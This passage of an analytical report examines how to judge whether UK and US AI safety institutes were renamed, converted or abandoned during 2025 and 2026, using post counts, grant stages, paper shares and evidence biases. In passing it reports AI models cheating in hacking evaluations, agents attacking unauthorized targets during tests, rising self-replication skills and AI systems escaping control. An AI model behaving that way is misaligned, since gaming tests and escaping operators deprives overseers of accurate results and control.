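| Grant notice | 1 | 1 |
| News | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 33 | 41 |

At its 2026 pace, the institute would publish about 50 posts a year, 1.5 times as many as in 2025, even though its budget fell slightly in cash terms. The increase came from assessments and research, while the number of news items fell. This looks more like an institute settling into a routine than one winding down. However, a count of posts is not a count of papers, and part of the rise could come from staff posting about work they previously would not have written up.

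Four of the UK institute's five assessments in 2026 covered Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra, and Kimi K3, and the fifth compared Chinese open models with closed frontier models. The institute published named findings on three American models in a period when the US center published none.

Neither the UK institute nor the US center publishes results for most of what it tests. Beaumont counted more than 30 models tested by the UK institute by the end of 2025, and the titles and summaries of the institute's posts gave results for five by name, at most a sixth. The US center had published five of its more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, at most an eighth. The small difference between these shares is not meaningful, because one total counts models and the other counts evaluations. The UK count leaves out findings that the institute shares in system cards and its yearly trends report.

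Sorting the same posts by risk area gives a less settled picture.

| Risk area | 2025 | 2026 to 26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and cyber defense | 0 | 9 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of control, including sabotage and deception | 7 | 11 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 6 | 1 |
| Persuasion, crime and other social effects | 6 | 6 |
| No single area | 14 | 12 |

Posts on hacking rose from zero to nine, but this may not mean the institute became a security office after its renaming in February 2025. Beaumont's review of 2025 describes expanded tests for hacking, chemistry and biology, so the work was under way before the posts appeared. Research on loss of control, which a security office would be expected to drop, rose from 21 to 27 percent of posts.

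That last result depends on a coding choice. Four of the eleven 2026 posts on loss of control, including the one on GPT-6 Astra, describe models misbehaving during hacking tests. If those four are filed under hacking, the share of posts on loss of control falls to 17 percent and the share on hacking rises to 32 percent. Neither choice is wrong, since an agent that attacks an unauthorized target raises both concerns. Coding such posts under both headings and reporting the overlap would be safer. On either coding, the institute still publishes on models that act against their operators' intentions, which counts against a complete conversion.

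A partnership notice and a major study also each add one to the blog count. In December 2025 the institute published its first paper in *Science*, a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants. That study counts as one of the year's 33 posts, and so does a preview of the institute's talks at an academic conference.

### Grants announced, awarded and spent

Research funding outside the institutes passes through stages, much like a public budget. A funder announces a program, awards grants, and then pays them over several years. Press releases usually give the announced amount, and the amount paid is the hardest to find.

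| Program | Announced | Awarded | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK systemic safety grants | Up to £200,000 a project, October 2024 | 20 projects by April 2025, at most £4M | Open |
| UK Challenge Fund | £5M, up to £200,000 a project | Open | Open |
| UK Alignment Project | £15M in 2025, £27M by February 2026 | 60 projects | Open |
| US safe learning program | $20M in 2023 | $10.9M in its first round, 2023 | Open |
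| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research | About $40M in early 2025 | Open | Open |

The Alignment Project's total funding grew by 80 percent in about seven months, to £27 million. The institute attributes this sum to a coalition that new partners had joined, so the increase isn't all public money. The first 60 projects would get £450,000 each on average if they shared the whole sum, but some of it may be for later rounds.

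This program is the clearest evidence that the institute continued to support alignment research after its name change. It would be stronger evidence of institutionalization if the government had promised further rounds, because funding can lapse after a single round without anyone deciding to end it.

The Challenge Fund could support 25 projects at its maximum grant, or more with smaller grants. In Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the minister, Feryal Clark, stressed economic growth and wider use of AI, while the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, named alignment and human oversight among the fund's purposes. The list of winners will show which of these priorities guided the awards.

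US agencies don't report AI safety as a separate budget line. The closest thing to a baseline is the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science. The program launched in 2023 with $20 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy, a private funder now called Coefficient Giving. Adding the NSF's total to Open Philanthropy's would count that contribution twice.

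To measure what happened to funding after 2024, an observer can search the NSF's public award database for grants under that program and any successor, and compare their start dates and amounts. The database lists the amount the agency intends to pay separately from the amount it has committed so far. If the committed amount stops growing before it reaches the intended amount, the agency may have ended the grant early. Searching by program is more reliable than searching for "AI safety" because applicants change their wording to suit the government in power.

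Private funders' figures need similar care. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call described a plan to award roughly $40 million over five months, so it doesn't show how much was awarded. The funder's public list of grants is a better source, but it can lag behind decisions, and it records a multi-year grant in full at the start. If a funder gives a university $9 million in 2025 for three years of work and nothing in 2026, such a list shows funding falling to zero, even though the researchers have $3 million for each year. Spreading each grant over its term corrects this.

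Dependence on one funder is a separate weakness, because that funder could end many projects at once by changing its mind. The Alignment Project's coalition is less exposed to this risk if each partner has made its own commitment, so an observer needs to know each partner's contribution as well as the £27 million total.

### Safety's share of AI research

Growth in safety papers and grants may only reflect growth in AI research as a whole. Analysts usually correct for this by dividing the number of safety papers by the number of all AI papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that safety made up about 2 percent of AI articles from 2017 to 2022. The number of safety articles published each year roughly quadrupled over that period.

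The number of safety papers can rise while their share of all papers falls, if the rest of the field grows faster. If 1,000 of 50,000 papers concern safety in one year and 1,800 of 120,000 do a few years later, the count has risen by 80 percent while the share has fallen from 2 to 1.5 percent. Someone could cite the count to argue that governments and funders had institutionalized safety research, or the share to argue the opposite.

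Whether the number of safety papers or their share of all papers is the better measure depends on how safety research works. If a method for monitoring AI agents works on any model once published, the number matters more, since extra papers on other topics don't make the method less useful. If each new kind of system needs its own safety work, the share is the better guide. The UK institute's posts suggest that this is at least partly true, because its staff had to rethink their tests after finding models cheating in all their evaluations of hacking ability.

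Measuring the share requires a way to identify safety papers. A keyword search is easy to run and repeat, but it misses papers that use other words. Only five of the UK institute's 74 posts from 2025 and 2026 have "safety" in the title, and three of those announce partnerships or joint statements. A search for "safety" would find only one of the 18 posts on loss of control. A search for "alignment" would find a few more, while "security" would also pick up ordinary computer security. When an institute or a funding agency changes its preferred terms, a keyword count can fall even if researchers continue the same work.

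The Georgetown estimate instead uses a classifier, a program trained to sort papers by their titles and abstracts. Classifiers cope better with new vocabulary but make errors of their own, and those errors matter more when the category is small. If s is the true share, r the proportion of safety papers the classifier finds, and f the proportion of other papers it wrongly labels as safety, then

measured share = s × r + (1 − s) × f

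Suppose 2 percent of papers are about safety, and a classifier identifies 80 percent of them but also mislabels 1 percent of other papers as safety papers. The measured share is then 1.6 + 0.98, or about 2.6 percent, and more than a third of the papers labeled as safety papers are about something else. If the true share halves to 1 percent, the measured share falls only to about 1.8 percent, a drop of about 30 percent, because the share of papers mislabeled as safety papers barely changes.

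An observer who knows r and f can calculate the true share from the measured one, but f is hard to estimate precisely. In a check of 1,000 papers unrelated to safety, a 1 percent error rate would produce about ten mistakes, give or take six. With a measured share of 2.6 percent, the true share could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.7 percent. Even a careful check of that size could not rule out that the share had halved, so small movements around 2 percent are weak evidence for any interpretation. Shares from two years are comparable only if the same version of the classifier sorted both years' papers, and a reported change means little unless it is larger than the classifier's margin of error.

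## Telling a new name from a new mission

Changes of vocabulary can mislead people who judge an office by its name, just as they can distort keyword counts. Between February 2025 and the autumn of 2026, governments renamed the UK institute, the US center (twice), the international network that both belong to, and a consortium through which NIST consults outside organizations. British ministers said the work would stay the same, while the American commerce secretary presented his renaming as a sharp break. An observer can check such claims by comparing each body before and after its renaming.

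### Five points to compare

The comparison covers the body's written mandate, the risks it deals with, the tasks its staff perform, who stays or leaves, and whom it answers to.

| Point | Change of name only | Conversion | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | The same duties in new words | New duties serve a different purpose | Duties disappear and no other body takes them on |
| Risks covered | The same list, perhaps with new labels | Some risks leave and others enter | Risks leave and nothing replaces them |
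| Tasks | Teams go on producing the same kinds of work | Staff move to different work | The work misses two successive occasions |
| People | Specialists stay | People with other skills replace them | Specialists leave and their posts stay empty |
| Whom it answers to | The same superior, or a new one with no more say over the work | A new superior chooses the projects or clears the findings | Nobody asks for the work |

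When the indicators disagree, the body's tasks should count most, because a minister can rewrite a mandate quickly, but staff need months to finish tests and studies. A change in whom the body answers to is the best early warning of a new mission, because a new superior needs time to alter the work.

An observer should compare an office's old mandate with its new one, and its earlier tasks with its current ones. A first mandate lists intentions, so almost any office's actual work looks diminished beside it. If a body that does unrelated work changed its name in the same week, the cause probably lies outside the office under study. The result can differ between risks, so each risk needs its own comparison.

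### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that the institute's work "won't change". The release also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The original mandate, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), named four priorities for testing.

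| Priority in 2023 | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, chemistry and biology | Continues, and a new team studies criminal misuse with the Home Office |
| Societal impacts | Bias and discrimination leave; persuasion and the effects of wide use continue |
| Safety and security of AI systems | Continues as research on safeguards |
| Loss of control | Continues as research on alignment, control and autonomy |

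The 2023 paper listed six kinds of societal impact: psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, effects on democracy, and systemic discrimination. Kyle removed biased outputs and discrimination. Free speech had not been among the priorities, so excluding it changed little.

The AI Security Institute continued its work on manipulation in a Human Influence team, and in April 2026 it published a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It also set up a Societal Resilience team, which monitors how frontier AI is spreading through different settings and sends risk assessments to the government. Privacy work may have been dropped, although no minister announced this. Privacy has no heading of its own among the seven example research areas that the institute listed in June 2026.

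Ten days after the Munich speech, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that his department was handling bias through other programs, such as its Fairness Innovation Challenge. If so, the work was transferred. But the government broke up the department in July 2026. If no successor runs a similar program, ministers will have abandoned the work in two steps, first by moving it out of the institute and then by breaking up the department that took it over.

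Loss of control is the better test of conversion, because it is a severe risk that needs no attacker. Ministers had not dropped it, although the February press release doesn't mention it. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle included in the institute's research the question of how AI could undermine human control. In his letter to the committee, he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves".

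The staff's later work supports his claim. In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *UK AISI's Alignment Team* described research on autonomous systems that could cause serious harm outside human control. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that success rates on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The testers found no model spontaneously trying to copy itself.

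The people at the AI Safety Institute changed little. Early in 2024 it hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its work on societal impacts, and he was still research director in June 2026. Its technical staff grew from 23 to more than 100 over that period.

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said at the renaming that its focus had been on security "from the start". He overstated the continuity, because ministers had promised at the 2023 launch to explore "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the loss of human control (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). For severe risks, though, the evidence suggests that only the name changed.

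### The British move that kept the name

A larger change came 17 months later, though the institute's name stayed the same. On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that he was redistributing DSIT's functions and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out the transfer.

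Moving closer to the prime minister could raise the institute's influence, but it also has drawbacks. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random. In the best-known departure so far, Jade Leung gave up the full-time post of chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons but became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). One such case is weak evidence for Hogarth's warning. The institute's budget also needs rechecking, because its funding to 2029/30 was set out in the plans of a department that Burnham has dissolved.

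The first public product of the new arrangement was a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Burnham on 29 November. The institute said that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but stressed how uncertain this was. It also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. Burnham asked for the letter to be published and told the institute to release details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

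The letter is strong evidence about which risks the institute covers, because a body that ministers had converted to work on hackers and criminals would be unlikely to write it. It is weaker evidence of independence, because Burnham wants an international agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and an alarming letter helps him. A published finding that embarrassed his own government would be stronger evidence of independence.

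### The United States, June 2025

The baseline for the US center is the strategic vision it issued in May 2024. The American National Standards Institute's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) describes the center's scope as "the spectrum of risks", including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. The Commerce Department said the vision rested on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science.

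In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced this with six tasks, listed in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the center's old name. Of the three named kinds of risk, it keeps only national security.

Three of the six tasks carry on the center's earlier work: writing voluntary guidelines, testing models under agreements with developers, and coordinating with other agencies. The remaining three serve competition with other countries:

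- assessing American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition
- looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems
- representing American interests against foreign regulation and seeking "US dominance" of international standards

Lutnick promised to free innovators from "censorship and regulations," but the center had never had the power to regulate anyone, so the promise took no powers away from it. His wording shows which audience he had in mind but is little evidence about the center's work.

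Lutnick told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, and that word probably matters more. In June 2025 a skeptical official could have used it to rule out research on models that escape their operators' control. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, that risk was demonstrable too, so the center's October guidance on agents that act without instruction fits the mandate as Lutnick wrote it. The scope of a narrow mandate can widen again without any change to its text, which is another reason to give more weight to tasks.

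Testing continued, and NIST reported in May 2026 that experts from across the government still took part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which the center had set up in November 2024. Paul Christiano, who joined as head of AI safety under Biden, still held the post in the summer of 2026. The center stayed inside NIST, though Lutnick named the bureau that administers export controls as one of its regular partners.

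The assessments of Chinese models are weaker evidence of a new mission than they seem, because a safety institute would also assess hacking and biological misuse, and the UK institute helped examine Kimi K3. The lack of comparable reports on American models is stronger evidence, since Lutnick's text covers "U.S. and adversary AI systems." The mandate doesn't require that imbalance, so other instructions or choices must have produced it.

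On paper, Lutnick mostly added new duties to old ones, which is layering. With a fixed budget, layering turns into conversion because the new duties take staff time from the old ones. The center's appropriation supports about 22 people. If they divided their time equally, three tasks would get about seven people each and six tasks would get fewer than four, so the testing team would shrink without anyone ordering it. Measuring how far this has gone would require data on how staff spend their hours, which NIST doesn't publish.

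### The consortium and the international network

NIST set up its AI Safety Institute Consortium in the center's early months to gather advice from companies and universities, and it grew to about 280 members. In May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and gave it six task groups. One covers bias, which might suggest that the US government kept a concern the UK government had dropped.

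ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a group that will work with the intelligence agencies' research arm on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning, to support the use of language models in intelligence analysis. "Bias" there means a defect in an analyst's tool. The concern with individual rights in the 2024 vision pointed instead to people whom a system treats unfairly. A word can stay in use after the mission changes, so a keyword search would show continuity.

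It is harder to judge whether NIST converted the consortium's work, because FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found no public record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. An observer can therefore compare only the mandates. By October the consortium had a "Task Group 8" on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents, which commented on the center's guidance, according to ExecutiveGov. That group wasn't among the six announced in May, so the consortium has since taken on more work related to loss of control.

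The international network's renaming is the simplest case. By February 2026 the AI Security Institute was calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founders had created it to cooperate on the science of testing, so the new name describes its original task better. The phrase "AI Safety Institutes" in the old name had also become inaccurate once the British and American members dropped "safety" from their own titles. That month the network summarized where its members agreed and disagreed about evaluations.

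This looks like a change of name only. An observer should record the decline in American participation separately, under tasks, whatever the network is called.

### When every agency must write "super intelligence"

The US center was renamed a second time after an executive order that the White House announced with the industry accord on 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and in documents not governed by statute.

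The renaming reached well beyond the center. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old general page on AI, which staff last edited the day after the announcement. The National Science Foundation, which funds research and doesn't test models before release, made the same change in *Super Intelligence*. The NSA now has a Super Intelligence Security Center.

Because the order covered every agency, the center would almost certainly have been renamed whether the White House valued it or meant to abandon it. The renaming therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change anyone's estimate. A search of federal websites for "artificial intelligence" will show a sharp drop after September 2026, but only because the wording changed.

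The center continued its work under the new name. On 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it, and testers use it to judge whether a model makes a biological or cyber attack easier. Publishing a method for comment is ordinary work for a standards agency. It is modest evidence against both abandonment and a complete halt to publication, though publishing a method does not embarrass any developer.

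### The informal line to the White House

The center's reporting line may be changing far more than its name. The Associated Press story on ABC News reported that officials were asked to answer informally to a White House office, which it did not identify. CNA had reported a plan in October to move three senior officials there, and the two accounts may describe the same arrangement. The AP story also included the White House's statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. Gizmodo reported in October that he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the force. If the center ended up working for the force, more of the center's findings would probably become secret.

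Four questions would show what the line means in practice:

- Who chooses the models that the center tests?
- Who sees the results first?
- Who can delay or change a publication?
- Who can remove an official who objects?

Early access to the center's results would only make the White House office another reader. Requiring the office's approval to publish would be conversion, because the center would no longer control its findings.

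The White House used some of these powers before it had a reporting line. It removed the center's director in April 2026, and in June the national cyber director was among the officials who told the center to stop publishing assessments. The informal line may therefore confirm control the White House already had. A change in the center's work after November, such as a canceled test or a draft that never appears in final form, would count as new.

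Britain also moved its institute closer to the head of government in 2026, but Burnham announced the transfer publicly and a named minister is now responsible for AI in the cabinet. The American change became known through two former officials who spoke anonymously. Because nothing is in writing, outsiders can't check its terms, and neither can the center's own staff if someone later claims they agreed to more.

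### Does a security remit narrow safety work or protect it?

Critics of the new remits argue that they narrowed safety work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that a pared-back approach risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". The best evidence for this is in the official texts, which explicitly removed bias from the British remit and dropped individual rights from the American one.

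AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected instead to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It argued that frontier models carry vulnerabilities that threaten national security. If so, an institute that works closely with the military may find it harder to say that a model is unfit for military use. That would be a serious problem, but the partnership is poor evidence that the renaming caused it. Kyle's letter describes the collaboration as existing work, and the 2023 mandate already included tests that only governments could run, since the tests required secret knowledge.

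The opposite argument is that the word "security" protects safety work from politicians who dislike the word "safety". The UK institute kept its research on loss of control and outlasted both a prime minister and its parent department. The Trump administration, which had mocked safety regulation, asked Congress for more money for the renamed center while seeking to cut the rest of NIST. A security remit may be what shielded these offices.

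Nobody can observe how the renamed offices would have fared under their old names, however. The UK institute's growth is weak evidence that the new name helped, because the institute was already planning to more than double its technical staff in early 2024, a year before its renaming. The clearest counterexample to the idea that security language protects a policy is Biden's reporting duty, which Trump revoked on his first day even though it rested on a national security statute. Companies disliked that duty, which suggests that the offices may have survived partly because they imposed no requirements on anyone.

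Security can also justify secrecy, as the June 2026 instruction to the US center showed, so a security remit may keep the testers employed while taking their findings away from the public. This isn't inevitable, since the UK institute went on publishing unfavorable results about named American models. For severe risks, the evidence favors the view that the remit protected the work in Britain. In the US it supports only the claim that the remit helped keep the office and its testing going, while somewhat limiting what outsiders can learn. For bias and individual rights, the critics are right in both countries.

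### What the comparison cannot detect

All five points depend on evidence such as a text, a report or a resignation, and staff who censor themselves may leave none. Suppose a team would normally propose ten studies a year but leaves out three it expects a superior to dislike, and the superior approves the other seven. The mandate, the staff list and the approval record would all look healthy.

This is a reasonable worry at the US center. The former officials who described the reporting line asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The removal of a director after four days, partly over his former employer, would make anyone who stayed more cautious. Neither fact shows that any particular researcher dropped a study.

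An observer making this comparison can also mistake a response to new AI capabilities for a change of mission. Kyle justified the British renaming partly by a rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. An office that followed the evidence would have moved staff toward work on hacking even without a new name. To tell these apart, an observer can check whether similar bodies that kept their names moved in the same direction, or whether the shift began before the renaming.

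Comparison with a similar institute can also help identify self-censorship. The US center had stopped publishing full assessments of American models well before the June 2026 instruction, while the UK institute, which worked with some of the same developers, published several. The comparison can't show whether cautious staff, reluctant companies or an undisclosed order caused the difference. Former employees could probably explain it, and their accounts would be more credible if several gave them independently and under their own names.

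## Correcting for evidence that is missing or unevenly visible

Self-censorship is only one reason the available evidence about AI safety governance is incomplete or skewed. Officials classify results and take down web pages, companies describe their own conduct, and journalists write most in the weeks after an accident. Collecting more of the same evidence doesn't help, because these errors don't average out. Some make governance look more abandoned than it is and others more institutionalized, so each needs its own correction.

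### Secrecy

A testing office that moves into classified settings can publish less while testing more. In a hypothetical case, an office tests 20 models in one year and publishes reports on 10. The next year it tests 30, but 18 of those tests are classified. If it publishes reports on half of the other 12, the number of reports falls by 40 percent, from 10 to six, even though the office tested 50 percent more models.

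An outsider who knows only the first year's 20 tests and the two publication counts can't work out that the office did 30 tests in the second year. But the outsider can calculate that if the office had done 20 tests again, the published share would have fallen from 50 percent to 30 percent (6 out of 20). If a known move into classified testing could explain a fall of that size, the drop in reports is weak evidence of abandonment.

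Both conditions hold for the US government. The center's agreements allow classified testing, and officials halted its published assessments in June 2026. The separate review process under the June executive order is even more secret. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many of its details were confidential.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, requested the details in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four agencies on 1 September (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A White House spokesperson replied that the government wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" even unclassified material (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety framework*). On 30 October the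 administration refused to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The refusal was still informative, because the government supplied an index of the withheld records. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarizes the index. The 30 records total 60 pages and include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Another 28 are emails and a letter to AI developers, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name the "trusted partners" cleared to use a model before its release.

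Outsiders know that officials used the process repeatedly over 12 weeks, starting five weeks before the date on the framework. That is better evidence that the practice exists than the August announcement is. It doesn't show how many models officials reviewed, since several emails could concern one model. The only record the government listed on the framework's legal authority was a draft executive order, which suggests that the practice is routine but has no statute of its own.

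Secrecy can also protect an office that has stopped working, because officials can claim to have run classified tests that nobody outside can check. An observer should code such claims as "unknown" and ask for totals that reveal nothing sensitive, such as the number of models tested each quarter. NIST gave such a total in May 2026, when it said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations.

Officials can also withhold work without classifying it. In October 2024, researchers in a NIST exercise spent two days attacking AI systems and found 139 new ways to make them malfunction. NIST finished its report near the end of the Biden administration but had not published it by August 2025, according to MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025). This biases the verdict in the other direction, because a count of publications makes late 2024 look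 less active than it was and so understates any later decline in the work.

### Deletion

The Commerce Department announced the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Six days later the link to the announcement produced an error message, then redirected to the center's website (CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). The department gave no immediate explanation. Anyone who searched its website afterwards could have concluded that the government had dropped the agreements.

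NIST issued its own announcement the same day, which is still available and names the companies and describes the terms. It also emailed the news to subscribers, and a copy of that bulletin was online in June. The deletion removed one copy of the announcement and is not evidence that testing stopped.

In a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times ran, unnamed people said White House officials had told the center to take the announcement down while they completed the June executive order. If so, the deletion is evidence about who controlled the center. The story also describes officials who resented the national cyber director's growing influence over testing, so the sources may have taken sides in that dispute.

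An edited page is harder to notice than a deleted one because it produces no error message. Observers can detect edits by saving a dated copy of every page when they first read it and comparing it with later versions. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine can supply copies from before the observer started. It doesn't copy every page, so a missing copy doesn't prove that a page never existed. Email bulletins, company announcements and partner governments' websites may supply the missing information.

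### Survivorship

Studies of safety frameworks usually start with the frameworks, so they leave out companies that never wrote one. Stelling and colleagues chose 12 companies because they had kept a promise from the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework. That suits a study of quality, but the median score of 18 percent does not cover companies that broke the promise.

The original list of signatories makes it possible to find companies that signed but published nothing. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy from September 2024, lists 16 names. Officials had added more companies to the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), by February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories and finds that eight had published nothing. METR's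 *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named most of the eight in December 2025.

| Joined | Signatories | Framework by December 2025 | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 16 | 10 | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| Later | 4 | 2 | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarized its existing practices, which METR did not count as a framework. Some of the eight may have published one since.

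The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the international survey of evidence, counted "at least 12" companies with frameworks. Twelve is 60 percent of the companies that promised them. The companies had agreed to publish by the Paris summit of February 2025. A March 2025 copy of METR's list shows 11 signatories with frameworks, one of them a draft, and Nvidia was the only addition in the next nine months. The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish, but progress nearly stopped once it had passed.

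Giving the eight a score of zero would lower the median for all 20 companies to the average of the second- and third-lowest of the 12 scores, which is somewhere between 8 and 18 percent. Zero is harsh for some of them. Inflection's founders had left for Microsoft two months before the summit, and a company that no longer trains frontier models has little to put in a framework. An observer can mark such cases "not applicable" but should record why.

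Counting only the measures that survived makes governance look more institutionalized than it is. An inventory of the laws and public bodies that exist in December 2026 leaves out Utah's failed bill, Britain's promised bill and the reporting rule that the Commerce Department never finalized. Reviewers can reduce this bias by starting from lists compiled before the outcome was known.

### Interested sources

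Companies control most of the evidence about themselves. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies only on what they had disclosed, so its results favor those that publish more, regardless of their actual practices.

Support from a company needs the same caution. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI talked to officials about preserving the US center's power and publicly asked for it to have more resources. OpenAI may value the center's competence, but it may also prefer a civilian tester it knows to security agencies that could slow a release, so its support is weak evidence that the center's tests are rigorous.

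Advocates often describe a gap that their own proposal would fill. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse, financed by fees from companies that opt in, that would assign auditors to developers. It states that safety claims "rely entirely" on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since the UK institute publishes unfavorable findings about named models, but the underlying point is good because a company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one.

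Claims from anonymous officials create a different problem, because they can seem better supported each time another outlet reprints them. ABC News, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) and La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* all carried the same Associated Press story about the center's informal reporting line, which relied on two former officials. Suppose the story is twice as likely to appear if the White House is taking control of the center as if it isn't. The story should then raise an observer's confidence in White House control from 50 to 67 percent. Someone who mistook the three copies for independent reports would double the odds three times and reach 89 percent. The two officials should also count as one source if they heard the news from the same colleague.

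A useful test for any source is whether it would have made the same claim if the opposite were true. A company would call its safety work serious either way, but the UK institute had no obvious reason to invent the account of its own agents' misconduct during a test, and the White House didn't volunteer its index of withheld records.

### Incidents

Attention and money arrive after scares. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that little may happen until "some scary thing happens", after which interest in strengthening the US center may surge. He called this "punctuated equilibria", evolutionary biology's term for long stable periods broken by short bursts of change. The Associated Press reported that Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning, and that he asked companies to police themselves after reports of AI systems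 escaping control.

If Bullock is right, evidence from the autumn of 2026 overstates how firmly governments and companies are committed. A simple correction is to sort the evidence by date, with a reasonable dividing line at the spring of 2026, when Anthropic held back Mythos. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the UK institute's budget to 2029/30 and the administration's $28 million request for the US center all came earlier, so the 2026 alarms can't explain them. The May testing agreements, the June order, the September accord and the companies' pauses came later and need a further check.

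Later doesn't mean worthless. Congress created the American board that inspects company auditors in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and the board was still working two decades later. It lasted because Congress had given it a statute and its own source of fees. An observer can measure how much of a reaction survives:

retained share = (level a year later − level before) / (peak − level before)

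For example, if an office published 4 reports in the year before an accident, 12 in the year after and 6 in the year after that, it would have retained (6 − 4) / (12 − 4), or 25 percent, of the increase.

The burst of activity in mid-2026 can't be fairly judged until the summer of 2027 at the earliest, and another incident could make even that too early. If no quiet year comes, an observer can look at risks that the scare didn't involve. The alarms of 2026 were mostly about hacking, so an increase in hacking tests is more likely to be a reaction to them than an increase in tests related to biological weapons is.

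### Geography

English-language sources cover Washington and London far more closely than Tokyo or Nairobi, where governments also joined the international network. Relying on these sources biases a worldwide verdict toward abandonment, because the most prominent official rejection of the word "safety" came from the US. Foreign outlets don't necessarily correct this bias. For example, the story on the US center in the Argentine newspaper La Nación is the Associated Press's English text.

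Omitting other countries can also hide broken promises. Of the 11 American companies that made the Seoul commitments, nine had published a framework by December 2025. Only three of the nine companies from other countries had done so, and none of the three Chinese companies had. Part of this gap may arise because the American nonprofit that looked for the frameworks missed some published only in Chinese.

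Using company safety frameworks as the indicator favors American practice. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of many public generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules mostly concern political content, so they do not replace a safety framework, but an observer who looks only for company frameworks would record nothing for China. Evaluators can correct for this by asking what each country does about a given risk, using coders who read the local languages, and recording "not searched" separately from "none found".

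### Targets

Once people watch an indicator, organizations learn to meet it with little effort, an effect economists call Goodhart's law. This minimal compliance then looks like institutionalization.

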